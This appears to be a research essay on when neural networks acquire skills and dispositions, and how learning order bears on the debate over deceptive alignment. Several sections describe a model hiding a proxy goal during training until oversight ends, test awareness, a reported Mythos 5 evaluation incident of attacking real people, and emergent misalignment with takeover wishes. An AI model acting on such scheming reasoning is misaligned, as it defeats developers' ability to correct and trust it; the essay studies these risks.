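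A more practical forecast uses word counts, which are available before training. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) examines when Pythia models learn individual facts, meaning when they start to prefer the right answer over a particular wrong one and keep preferring it. The forecast is based on how strongly the counts of single words, pairs and triples in the training text favor the right answer. Picozzi fitted the relation between these counts and learning times on one set of facts, then applied it unchanged to new facts in models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The predictions explained 78% to 79% of the variation in the learning curves, and the predicted learning times were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in training steps.

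This is a prediction from data, but it does not test the strongest-first rule. It uses counts rather than modes, and the timing comes from facts whose learning Picozzi had already observed.

Picozzi also ran a randomized experiment with an artificial language, in which facts differed only in how much context a model had to combine to tell the right answer from the wrong one. The facts that required combining more context took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn. In further experiments with three transformer designs and two other artificial languages, the ratio was between 1.75 and 2.86. Because Picozzi assigned the facts at random, their frequency cannot explain the delay.

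*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* also found limits to simple counts.

This 2025 paper trained models on speech to children, paired with tokens that stand for things in the scene. At first, the models' progress in linking words to the scene followed how often the words and tokens occurred together, but in transformers, later progress did not.

The starting weights may also affect when a model acquires a skill. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models of 254 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of text. One started from random weights, and each of the others had first been trained on formal logic, simple algorithms or bracket-like languages. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the logic-trained model reached a mean accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that started from random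 weights. The logic-trained and bracket-trained models ended up equally good at predicting text, but the logic-trained model's final accuracy on the tasks was 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for the bracket-trained model. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once at this length. If the result holds, the timing depends on the starting weights as well as the statistics of the text, just as head starts can change the timing in a linear network.

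### Separating strength from frequency and difficulty

The rule that the strongest mode is learned first predicts the early word-frequency stage and the order of categories in the organism sentences. Frequency predicts the early stage equally well. Nobody has calculated mode strengths for the tasks of Liu and colleagues, and it is unclear how to do so. A random string that a model must copy probably never occurred in its training text, so it has no column in a table of contexts and next words. The difficulty and composition of the tasks could explain most of the order in which they are learned, without any reference to modes.

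An experiment could separate these explanations by changing strength while keeping frequency fixed. It could use four invented creatures and six properties, with three properties per creature and each property belonging to two creatures. In a grouped version, two creatures share three properties and the other two share the remaining three. In a scattered version, every pair of creatures shares exactly one property. Each creature and each property occurs equally often in both versions, but the strengths differ.

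| | Grouped | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 12 | 12 |
| Strengths of the modes | 2.45, 2.45, 0, 0 | 2.45, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 |
| Weakest nonzero mode half-learned, $u_0 = 0.001$ | 1.59τ | 2.56τ |

An explanation based only on frequency predicts that a network will learn both versions equally fast. The linear theory predicts that it will finish the grouped version first. An explanation based on difficulty predicts the same order, since the grouped version has less to remember. But the linear theory also predicts that the two versions should take equally long when the scattered facts are about 1.6 times as frequent, because their modes grow faster when they appear more often. Neither version has a component that must be learned first, so composition doesn't affect the comparison.

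The figure of 1.6 applies to a two-layer linear network trained by gradient descent, and would probably be different for a transformer trained with Adam and cross-entropy. Researchers could still repeat the experiment with several arrangements of creatures and properties, calculate the strengths before training, and check whether the break-even frequency rises and falls with them.

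## Why learning order matters to the argument about deceptive alignment

Suppose a developer trains a model to keep accurate accounts, but the model acquires the goal of making the books balance. Both goals usually lead to the same entries. But when a receipt is missing, accurate books show a gap, and a model with the second goal would invent an entry to close it. During training, the developer would notice the invented entry and correct the model. A model that knew this could keep its goal by reporting every gap honestly until training ended, then start inventing entries once nobody was checking.

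A deceptively aligned model has a different goal from the intended one and behaves well during training so that its goal won't be changed. Some researchers call this scheming. Not every dishonest model is deceptively aligned. A model that flatters users because flattery earned high ratings has no hidden plan, and a model whose goal is the rating itself has no reason to resist training that rewards high ratings.

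A deceptively aligned model and an aligned one give the same answers in training, so the developer can't use those answers to tell them apart. The dispute is therefore about whether training is more likely to produce a deceptively aligned model or an aligned one, and much of it depends on what the model learns first.

### The order of events in the standard account

The best-known account is *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. It compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training. The first, which he calls internally aligned, has the intended goal built in. The second, which he calls corrigibly aligned, has the goal of doing whatever the developer intends, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is. The third is deceptively aligned.

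All three start with proxies, which are rough goals (such as balanced books) that usually go along with the intended one. Training then improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world. To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because correcting a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, while there is still much to learn about the world. He expects the model's knowledge to improve faster than its proxies, so that its picture of what the developer wants is more accurate than the goal it pursues.

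Training can close this gap by replacing the proxy with a pointer to what the model knows about the developer's intentions, which produces corrigible alignment, or by extending the proxy into the distant future. A model that aims for balanced books for years to come, and understands training, can work out that it should keep accurate accounts for now. Hubinger considers the second change easier because a pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing (the accounting standard, the manager's instructions or the contents of some file), and the model performs worse whenever the pointer picks out the wrong one. After the second change, the proxy no longer affects performance, so training does not correct it.

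In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk doubted that making a goal long-term is such a small change, since the model must also be able to plan that far ahead. He also doubted that there would be a gap between the model's goal and its knowledge of the intended goal. A model might develop a detailed concept of the intended goal mainly because it was already using that concept as its target, in which case the goal and the knowledge would improve together.

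### When the order affects the outcome

The order matters only if it changes the final model. evhub calls training highly path-dependent if similar runs can end in very different models because of what happened during training. If path dependence is low, similar runs end in essentially the same model whatever happened early on.

He found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes performed very differently on other tests. But small networks trained on arithmetic can produce poor answers for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm, which suggests that the early stages may matter little. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

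Deep linear networks can learn in a strict order and still have low path dependence. With uncorrelated inputs and enough hidden units, every run that reaches the minimum ends with the same input-output map, whichever mode it learned first. So the argument about deceptive alignment requires showing both that a model understands its intended goal early and that this early stage rules out some later outcomes.

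If path dependence is low, the outcome depends on which kind of model training favors overall. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model is simpler to specify, because almost any long-term goal will do, but needs extra computation to work out how to behave. He expects simplicity to matter more, so he predicts deception in this case too. An argument about the order of events does not rebut that prediction.

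### Wheaton's ordering argument

David Wheaton argued in 2023 that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely to emerge by default in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. He assumed that developers would pretrain such a system on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it with human feedback on many kinds of tasks, aiming for it to follow directions within ethical limits.

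Deceptive alignment requires a model to have four properties: an understanding of the intended goal, strong goal-directedness, goals that reach beyond the current training episode (one attempt at a task), and situational awareness, including knowledge of how its present behavior affects future changes to its weights. Wheaton argues that the model understands the intended goal before it develops any of the other three properties.

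His argument relies on what he calls differential adversarial examples. These are training examples on which a model with the intended goal and a model with a proxy goal would behave differently if neither were deceptive. The missing receipt is one of them. Training on these examples can correct a wrong goal, but only until the model starts hiding that goal.

**Understanding before goal-directedness.** A pretrained model already has concepts of following directions and of ethical limits, because both are common in text. Wheaton thinks it has no dangerous goals at that stage, only something like predicting the next token. Pretraining thus gives these concepts the kind of head start that can reverse the usual strongest-first order. When fine-tuning begins to give the model goals, it can use the existing concepts instead of building a separate proxy.

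Even if a model learns a proxy goal first, it should still understand the right goal before it cares about anything after the current episode. During that period it has no reason to hide its wrong goal, so it invents the missing entry and training corrects it. Wheaton expects this period to be long because gradient descent improves performance only on the current batch of examples, and a model that gave up some of that performance for later gains would do worse. Developers may eventually train for long-term goals on purpose, but he expects them to start with short tasks.

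**Understanding before situational awareness.** Most internet text contains no information about the model trained on it, so pretraining gives the model little reason to learn that it is a model in training. In fine-tuning, a model whose goals end with the episode has little use for knowing about future changes to its weights.

Wheaton adds that long-term goals and situational awareness are useful for deception only when a model has both. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed, so it should not push the model toward either property until the other is present.

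A simple formula shows how far this last point goes. Let $h$ be how far ahead the model's goals reach, and $k$ how much it uses its knowledge of training. Suppose deception improves the training score by $g\,h\,k$, while longer-term goals cost $c\,h$ because they distract from the current task. The effect of a slight increase in $h$ is then

$$g\,k - c.$$

Training shortens the model's horizon while $k$ is below $c/g$ and lengthens it once $k$ is above $c/g$. $k$ can grow for reasons unrelated to deception. Hubinger points out that a language model has to know about machine learning to predict papers on the subject, and that an agent needs to understand its own situation to act effectively. On these assumptions, the effect Wheaton describes delays deception but doesn't prevent it.

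Wheaton would reject the assumption that the benefit grows smoothly with $h$. In his view, deception benefits the model only if its goals extend past the end of oversight, which may be very far off. A slightly longer horizon then has a drawback and no benefit, however much the model knows, so gradient descent never begins to lengthen it. Much of his disagreement with Hubinger is about whether that first small increase helps.

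### Objections and replies

The most basic objection on the forums was that a model can understand a goal without adopting it. Just as a person can understand a religion without believing in it, a model may perfectly represent what its developer wants while the part that selects actions uses something else. Defenders of the argument replied that the differential examples penalize any other target, so training should connect the selection of actions to the right concept. Wheaton also expects a network's later layers to select its goals from concepts that earlier layers have already computed.

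Language models do something similar with grammar. In the Pythia models, the hidden activity encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the models used this information to choose a verb, and further training closed the gap. But every wrong verb raised the loss. Training closes this gap for a goal only if the data contain enough cases that separate the goal from the proxies, and only while the model still acts on its proxy in those cases.

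Another commenter asked how well a model has to understand the intended goal, since a poor version of it would be just one more proxy. Wheaton replied that the model only has to aim at its best idea of the goal, even a flawed one. It then can't pretend to follow the intended goal, because it doesn't know of any difference between that goal and its own, and training will improve the idea whenever it causes a mistake. A model with a separate goal and the same flawed idea of the intended one could begin deceiving at once. This reply depends on how a model's goal changes as it learns more. The commenter worried that a model might keep its early, rough version as a fixed goal. Further learning would then reveal how that version differs from the intended goal, and the model would have a reason to hide the difference.

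Some doubted that developers can build enough differential examples to rule out every wrong goal. Wheaton answered that deceptive alignment requires such examples, since a model whose goal never conflicted with training would have no reason to deceive. His answer shows that some examples exist, but not that they are common enough to correct the goal in time. Another objection was that a skilled deceiver would leave no such examples. Wheaton replied that the model in question has no long-term goal yet and so is not deceiving anyone.

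Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on scheming in 2023, put more weight on the number of goals that could lead to it. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, very many goals would lead a model to perform well. Training might land on one of them by chance and reinforce it, or move the model's goals towards one because that is an easy way to improve performance. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

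Wheaton answered a similar point on the forum by arguing that nearly all of these goals would fail on differential examples before the model became capable of deception. This answer is strong only if understanding develops well before long-term goals, rather than at the same time. So Carlsmith's larger number of candidate goals doesn't settle the matter without an estimate of the timing.

A model's horizon might also lengthen suddenly. One critic noted that an argument sometimes persuades people who have never thought about the distant future to care about it. Wheaton replied that human learning is a poor guide to gradient descent, where even a rapid change has to begin with a tiny step that improves performance.

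The same critic thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably already knew enough about gradient descent for situational awareness, and that a model with long-term goals would be about 90% likely to acquire the dangerous kind before it understood its intended goal. Wheaton agreed that such models have the basic concepts but thought they would need more training to apply them to themselves. He conceded that he was less confident about this premise than about the others.

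That concession makes the figure of 1% harder to support. Wheaton treats all three dangerous orders as necessary but gives no separate probabilities. If the last has a 90% probability given the first two, the probability of the first two together can be at most about 1.1%. For example, the first could have a probability of about 10%, and the second about 11% given the first. The critic found the first too unclear to estimate and the second uncertain but possibly low.

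Commenters disagreed even about which stage of training to worry about. One thought that if a model was deceptively aligned, it had most likely become so during pretraining, because a model that aims to predict text would have to change much less to aim at predicting well in fine-tuning than to become deceptive. Another thought pretraining alone was so unlikely to produce deceptive alignment that he offered to bet against it.

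Hubinger gave a probability of about 80% that some models would be deceptively aligned if the first transformative AI came from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments, but only about 30% if it came from GPT-style language modeling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Wheaton's assumption of a long pretraining stage followed by short tasks is closer to the language modeling case.

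### Situational awareness in 2026

Recent Claude models often treat situations as tests. Their developer, Anthropic, measures this from the model's internal activity and counts only cases where treating the situation as a test seems to have shaped a real choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 met this criterion in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

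The audits were tests, so the rate does not show whether the model can tell a test from real use. A model that always suspected a test would also suspect one in every audit.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be wrong. An earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other developers.

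This last finding supports the objection that a model can understand something without adopting it, at least for a particular rule, because the model could state the relevant fact and still act against it. It is not evidence of deceptive alignment, which would require the model to be protecting a long-term goal.

The evidence shows that we can't rely on capable models to lack situational awareness. But Wheaton's third premise is about whether models develop it before or after they understand what their developers want. The tested models could already describe what their developers want, so the tests don't show which came first. The tests also measured only whether models suspect they are being evaluated. Wheaton's argument requires models to know that their answers will change their weights, and to care about what happens after the change.

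### What a finished model can reveal

Tests on a finished model can show which of the four properties it has. For example, if reliable tests found no sign that a model could plan beyond a single task, it could not yet be deceptively aligned. But tests can miss abilities. The image generators were able to draw a small blue circle before ordinary prompts could get them to do it.

The order in which the properties appeared is much harder to recover. Suppose that in one training run of 100,000 steps, the model understands the intended goal at step 10,000 and acquires long-term goals at step 40,000, and that in another run the order is reversed. Both models end up with both properties, and if the second is deceptively aligned, they also behave alike. They would differ in their internal goals, which current methods cannot read. Hubinger considered better tools for reading them the most important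 need in alignment research.

Some safety assessments therefore treat the training process as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes one argument from how the company trained its models and another from tests of the trained models. It calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on the training and "unlikely" based on the tests, and lists underestimated evaluation awareness among the limitations. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to claim, among other things, that training never rewarded a model for subverting their control, which tests of the finished model alone could not establish.

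A developer who saved checkpoints could test each one for the four properties. Outside evaluators have often had access only to the final checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only that checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development.

Even with a full set of checkpoints, behavior in tests becomes less reliable evidence of a model's goals once the model can recognize tests, and Wheaton's and Hubinger's predictions differ most after that point. Reading the reasoning that models write before acting might help, but that reasoning may not remain informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

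### The missing quantities

To decide between these positions, a theory of learning order, whether or not it came from linear networks, would have to supply four things:

- **The emergence time of each property.** All four times need a stated threshold and a margin of error. For understanding, the test should be whether training could turn the concept into a goal, since a model may answer questions about a concept long before that.
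- **The amount of correction in between.** If understanding emerges at step 10,000 and long-term goals at step 40,000, with 500 examples per step and one differential example in every thousand, the model sees 15,000 of them in the interval. The theory would also have to say how many it takes to change a goal.
- **The immediate gain from each possible change.** When the model's knowledge is ahead of its goal, this means comparing how fast the loss falls if training improves the pointer to the intended goal with how fast it falls if training lengthens the horizon of the proxy. Wheaton's position requires the second gain to be zero or negative at the first small step.
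- **The degree of path dependence.** This is how much the final goal differs between runs that acquire the same properties in different orders. If it does not differ, the first three quantities cannot decide the matter, and the dispute returns to whether training favors simple models or fast ones.

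## Could the theory predict when a disposition appears?

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty or flattery. If the training data fixed the order of learning, a developer could estimate when a model would acquire a particular disposition and test it closely around that time. Extending the linear theory to this use takes five premises:

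1. The disposition corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers can measure.
2. Developers can compute its strength from the data before training.
3. Training keeps to a regime in which strength sets the order.
4. The behavior follows soon after the direction forms.
5. All of this carries over to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where developers do much of the work of shaping a model's behavior.

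For a linear network with small, aligned starting weights, the exact solution guarantees that the network learns stronger patterns in the data first, and that anyone with the data can compute the order. Applying this prediction to language models would require separate evidence for each premise.

### An illustration with 100 situations

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a two-layer linear network trains on many situations, each of which makes up 0.1% of the examples and has its own input at right angles to all the others. A narrow behavior, quoting the refund period when a customer asks about returns, is correct in one situation, and a broader one, admitting uncertainty, is correct in 100. Every mode starts at 0.001.

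Each input is switched on in 0.1% of the examples, so its variance $q$ is 0.001. The earlier equation for inputs of unequal variance gives the time to half-learning as

$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{\tau}{2qm}\,\ln\left(\frac{m}{u_0} - 1\right),$$

where $m$ is the amount of the mode in the correct input-output map. For the refund answer, $m$ is 1. Admitting uncertainty has a 1 in each of 100 situations, and because the patterns of a mode must have length one, its $m$ is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The two times are

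$$\frac{\tau}{0.002}\ln(999) \approx 3{,}450\,\tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\tau}{0.02}\ln(9{,}999) \approx 460\,\tau.$$

When the network is halfway to admitting uncertainty in all 100 situations, it has learned about 0.25% of the refund answer. It learns the broad behavior first because all 100 situations train the same weights from the hidden layer to a single output, and as those weights grow, the input weights for each situation grow faster. Only one situation trains the output weights for the refund answer.

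But the broad behavior also occurs in 10% of the examples, a hundred times as many as the narrow one. If a single situation made up 10% of the data, the network would half-learn its answer in about 35τ. Spreading a fixed number of examples over $k$ situations divides the strength of the mode by $\sqrt{k}$, so breadth by itself slows learning. A broad disposition appears early only if it has enough extra examples to make up for this.

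The illustration also leaves out the extension of a tendency to new situations, which is part of what people usually mean by a disposition. Because the inputs are at right angles, a 101st situation has nothing in common with the first 100, and the network would not express uncertainty there. Real situations resemble one another, and whether a tendency extends to new ones depends on how the network represents the resemblance.

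### Broad misbehavior from narrow data

In the illustration, the data contain many examples of the broad behavior. Fine-tuning can also produce a broad disposition from data that contain only a narrow one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering.

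In a very simple linear account, fine-tuning adjusts one layer of weights on top of fixed internal vectors, all of the same length. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the training prompt and some other prompt. When the model has learned an amount $u$ of the bad behavior on the training prompt, it shows an amount $cu$ on the other prompt. With $c = 0.1$, a model that has fully learned the behavior on the training prompt shows a tenth of it on the other. So misbehavior should be weaker on prompts further from the training data, and it should grow in step as the model learns the narrow task.

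In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts farther from the training data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and, before fine-tuning, measured how far each prompt's internal vector lay from the average vector of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The mean rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, so single prompts are probably less predictable than −0.73 suggests.

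Rewriting bad advice as code, with the same content, also made the training less effective at producing misbehavior. The average reduction across the format experiments was 52.5%. This fits the linear account, since code is less like an ordinary chat question than advice is.

The evidence supports the linear account less well on timing, that is, on whether misbehavior also rises in step with the narrow task.

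### Does a disposition have a direction?

Researchers can find a direction for some dispositions very early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue stories about a malicious character and about a harmless one, then subtracted its average internal activity for the harmless character from its average for the malicious one. They call the difference a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes should make the text more malicious. They did the same for sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), rudeness and humor.

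Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. The results were qualitatively similar in Apertus, a model with a different data mix. So the premise looks sound for traits that a model can act out on request.

The case for prediction looks weaker for misalignment in general. Earlier work reported that models misaligned by different data sets share nearly the same direction, but Li and colleagues found that this held only for similar data sets. In their OLMo models, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, while those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a mean cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it misbehave more. A forecaster would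 therefore have to know which of several directions the data will strengthen.

Deceptive alignment adds a further difficulty, because extracting a persona vector requires text in which the model plainly shows the trait, and a deceptively aligned model behaves well in training. Researchers can ask a model to play a deceiver, but a model that is actually deceptive might represent deception along a different direction.

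### Computing strength before training

In the linear theory, a mode's strength is calculated from the input-output correlation matrix. Doing this for honesty would require data that records how honest each example is, which ordinary text doesn't include.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report an order that resembles the theory's. Evil, which they describe as shallow and ubiquitous online, reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. They attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is. But they offer this explanation after the fact, and like the studies of skills in language models, it doesn't separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

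A more direct test is to make a forecast from the training data and then train the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning data sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on given data will significantly increase a given failure, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. In their best method, a language model reads the data and rates how strongly they encourage that failure and how broadly they encourage misbehavior in general. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning.

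They tested the method on new data sets and on the five most capable models, which they had held back. When comparing a random case where the failure increased with a random case where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly did so between 48% and 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probabilities themselves were less impressive, with a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting the actual rate of about 22%.

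So fine-tuning data contain information about which dispositions will appear, and Chen and colleagues found that the choice of data set mattered more than the model or the kind of failure. But that information comes from a reader's judgement of what the text means. The method depends almost entirely on the rating of breadth, which nobody has connected to a singular value. It also predicts only whether a failure will increase, not when.

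The result also depends partly on the starting model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards.

### Does strength set the order in fine-tuning?

Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to linear in the weights, which is the lazy regime. If so, the calculation with 100 situations changes. A mode with input variance $q$ is then half-learned at $\tau \ln 2 / q$, up to a constant factor, regardless of its $m$, as in a network with one weight matrix. That time is about 690τ for both the refund answer and the admission of uncertainty, so the broad disposition no longer appears first.

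Pretraining can restore the broad disposition's lead over the narrow one. Suppose the pretrained network already represents the 100 situations as slightly similar, with a cosine of 0.1 between any two. What they have in common is then learned at a rate of $0.001 \times (1 + 99 \times 0.1) = 0.0109$, and what distinguishes them at a rate of $0.001 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.0009$. The network half-learns to admit uncertainty at about 64τ and to quote the refund period at about 760τ. The order now depends on similarities in the pretrained network, so a forecaster would have to measure them there.

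Pretraining builds new representations, so it should be closer to the rich regime, but developers run it with Adam or Muon, which can weaken or reverse the strongest-first order.

### From direction to behavior

The proposal assumes that the behavior appears soon after the direction forms. The persona vectors cannot test this, because the model must produce text showing the trait before the method has anything to average. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out, the method would miss a direction that formed before then.

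The direction for evil exists from the first 0.22% of pretraining onwards, and it still works in the finished chat model, which is not evil in normal use. The direction lets the model play a malicious character, but a disposition requires the model to behave that way without being asked. The disposition may not appear until the end of training, if it appears at all. Later training also changed how easily the directions took effect. Training on example answers reduced this only for rudeness, and training on preferences between answers then reduced it for evil and sycophancy.

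Sycophantic behavior may even appear before the internal direction associated with it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OLMo-2 in which a suggested answer began to sway the model within a few billion tokens of pretraining. It also cites a study that found the directions for such cues in OLMo-2 were largely established later, during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Either the behavior came before the direction, or the early behavior relied on a different direction that the second study did not measure. In the image generators described earlier, by contrast, the ability came before ordinary prompts reliably revealed it. There doesn't seem to be a standard delay between internal change and visible behavior that a forecaster could add.

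### When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a disposition appearing during training, because researchers can reproduce it with a few hours of fine-tuning and save checkpoints throughout.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported the sharpest early result in 2025. They fine-tuned only a single low-rank adapter of rank one and found a sudden transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. Their signal was a rotation of the adapter's weights. At each step, they measured the cosine of the angle between the direction back to the weights five steps earlier and the direction on to the weights five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back on themselves.

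Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and risky financial advice. They too saw a spike in the rotation, at about step 200. They measured misbehavior at every 25th step by asking eight harmless questions 50 times each. The spike did not coincide with the misbehavior, and it did not recur when they later retrained the model on the same advice. The comparison is also flawed, because the spike comes from the small adapter and the misbehavior scores come from a larger one. Even a reliable rotation would mark the change while it was happening, much like the noise that peaks in the middle of a drop in a linear network.

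The apparent speed of a change can easily mislead. Forty examples of good advice seemed to correct the misaligned model, and later examples of bad advice did not bring the misbehavior back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the change in behavior into parts and found, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also places that decline at 97% of training. The 3% and 97% figures may be two readings of the same number, so the order of the changes is safer to rely on than the timing.

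Schreiber and Goldstein's study has the most data on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds each, and trained a second copy of each model on secure code for comparison. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the copy trained on insecure code did not score significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds. The table lists all seven runs in which misalignment appeared.

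| Model | Seed | Last safe step, of 40 | Insecure coding learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the narrow task before any misalignment showed. Measured in steps, the onset ranged from a fifth to nine tenths of the way through training. For Qwen3-235B, changing only the seed halved the last safe step. Some of this spread may come from the test, because the onset is the point where a difference becomes statistically significant, and a more sensitive test would detect it sooner.

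These runs contradict the simple linear account, in which misbehavior rises in step with the narrow task. On that account, misbehavior should stop increasing once a model has fully learned the task. The account might still hold if progress is measured by training loss. Even after a model writes insecure code every time it is asked, the probability it assigns to that code may keep rising, which lowers the loss. In most of the cases in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. Loss may therefore be a better measure of progress than task scores or training steps, but a forecaster would still need to know the loss at which misbehavior begins.

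The order can also reverse. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned only 38.6% of the task on average. They note that reckless medical advice is close to what their test measures, since many of its sentences are about harm and safety. They also tracked truthfulness in the insecure-code runs, using a standard set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness declined late in 11 of the 13 affected runs but almost immediately in the other two, when a DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run had learned 5.9% of the task and a Llama-3.1-70B run had learned none of it.

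Schreiber and Goldstein call the early pattern "Generalize-First" and the late one "Solve-Then-Generalize". Both models with an early decline followed the late pattern with their other seed, so the order depended on chance even when the model and training task stayed the same. In the calculation for the illustration with 100 situations, however, the broad behavior comes first from every small random start.

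None of these studies predicted when the change would happen. They located it afterwards from saved checkpoints, and Schreiber and Goldstein leave open what determines which pattern a model will follow. If the seed really can halve the time to onset or reverse the order, a forecast based on the model and data could at best give a range of times.

### Reinforcement learning

The data set in supervised training is fixed, so its correlations can be computed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are the data, so the correlations change as the model learns. If the model never shows a behavior, training can't reward it, however valuable the behavior would be.

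It may still be possible to calculate the timing. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, by Patel, Saxe and colleagues, describes a learner that makes $T$ yes-or-no decisions in a row and gets a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability $P$, the learner gets a reward and updates its weights in a fraction $P^T$ of its attempts. With six decisions, that fraction is 1.6% when $P$ is 0.5 (chance level), 12% when $P$ is 0.7 and 53% when $P$ is 0.9. Learning therefore starts with a plateau and then speeds up.

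The curve looks like the learning of a mode in a deep linear network, but the plateau occurs because reward is rare. The same learner shows no plateau under supervised fine-tuning, where it gets feedback on every decision. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raises $P$ and so shortens the plateau. Patel and colleagues also observed this in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model learning to solve school mathematics problems.

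For a disposition, the analogous quantities would be how often the model already shows the behavior when reinforcement learning begins and how reliably reward follows it. Developers could measure the first by sampling the model's output. But the argument about deceptive alignment concerns competing dispositions that one reward could strengthen equally well, and the solved model has none, because it has a single task and its pretrained features stay frozen.

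### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about theory in general. They argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a theory that would describe how neural networks train, as mechanics describes how bodies move. Anyone training a network can record every weight and gradient, and repeat the run with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and they list foundations for AI safety work among its uses. A government can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory might identify which variables are worth describing.

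They also limit the theory mostly to predicting coarse statistics, such as the average error over a whole data set. The best-known regularity of this kind is that a language model's error falls as a power law as its size, data and computation increase. No theory can yet predict even the exponents of this law from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. A disposition may be harder still to predict, because a model that deceives its developers in one situation out of ten thousand has almost the same average error as one that never does. A theory could therefore predict the average error perfectly without predicting the deceit.

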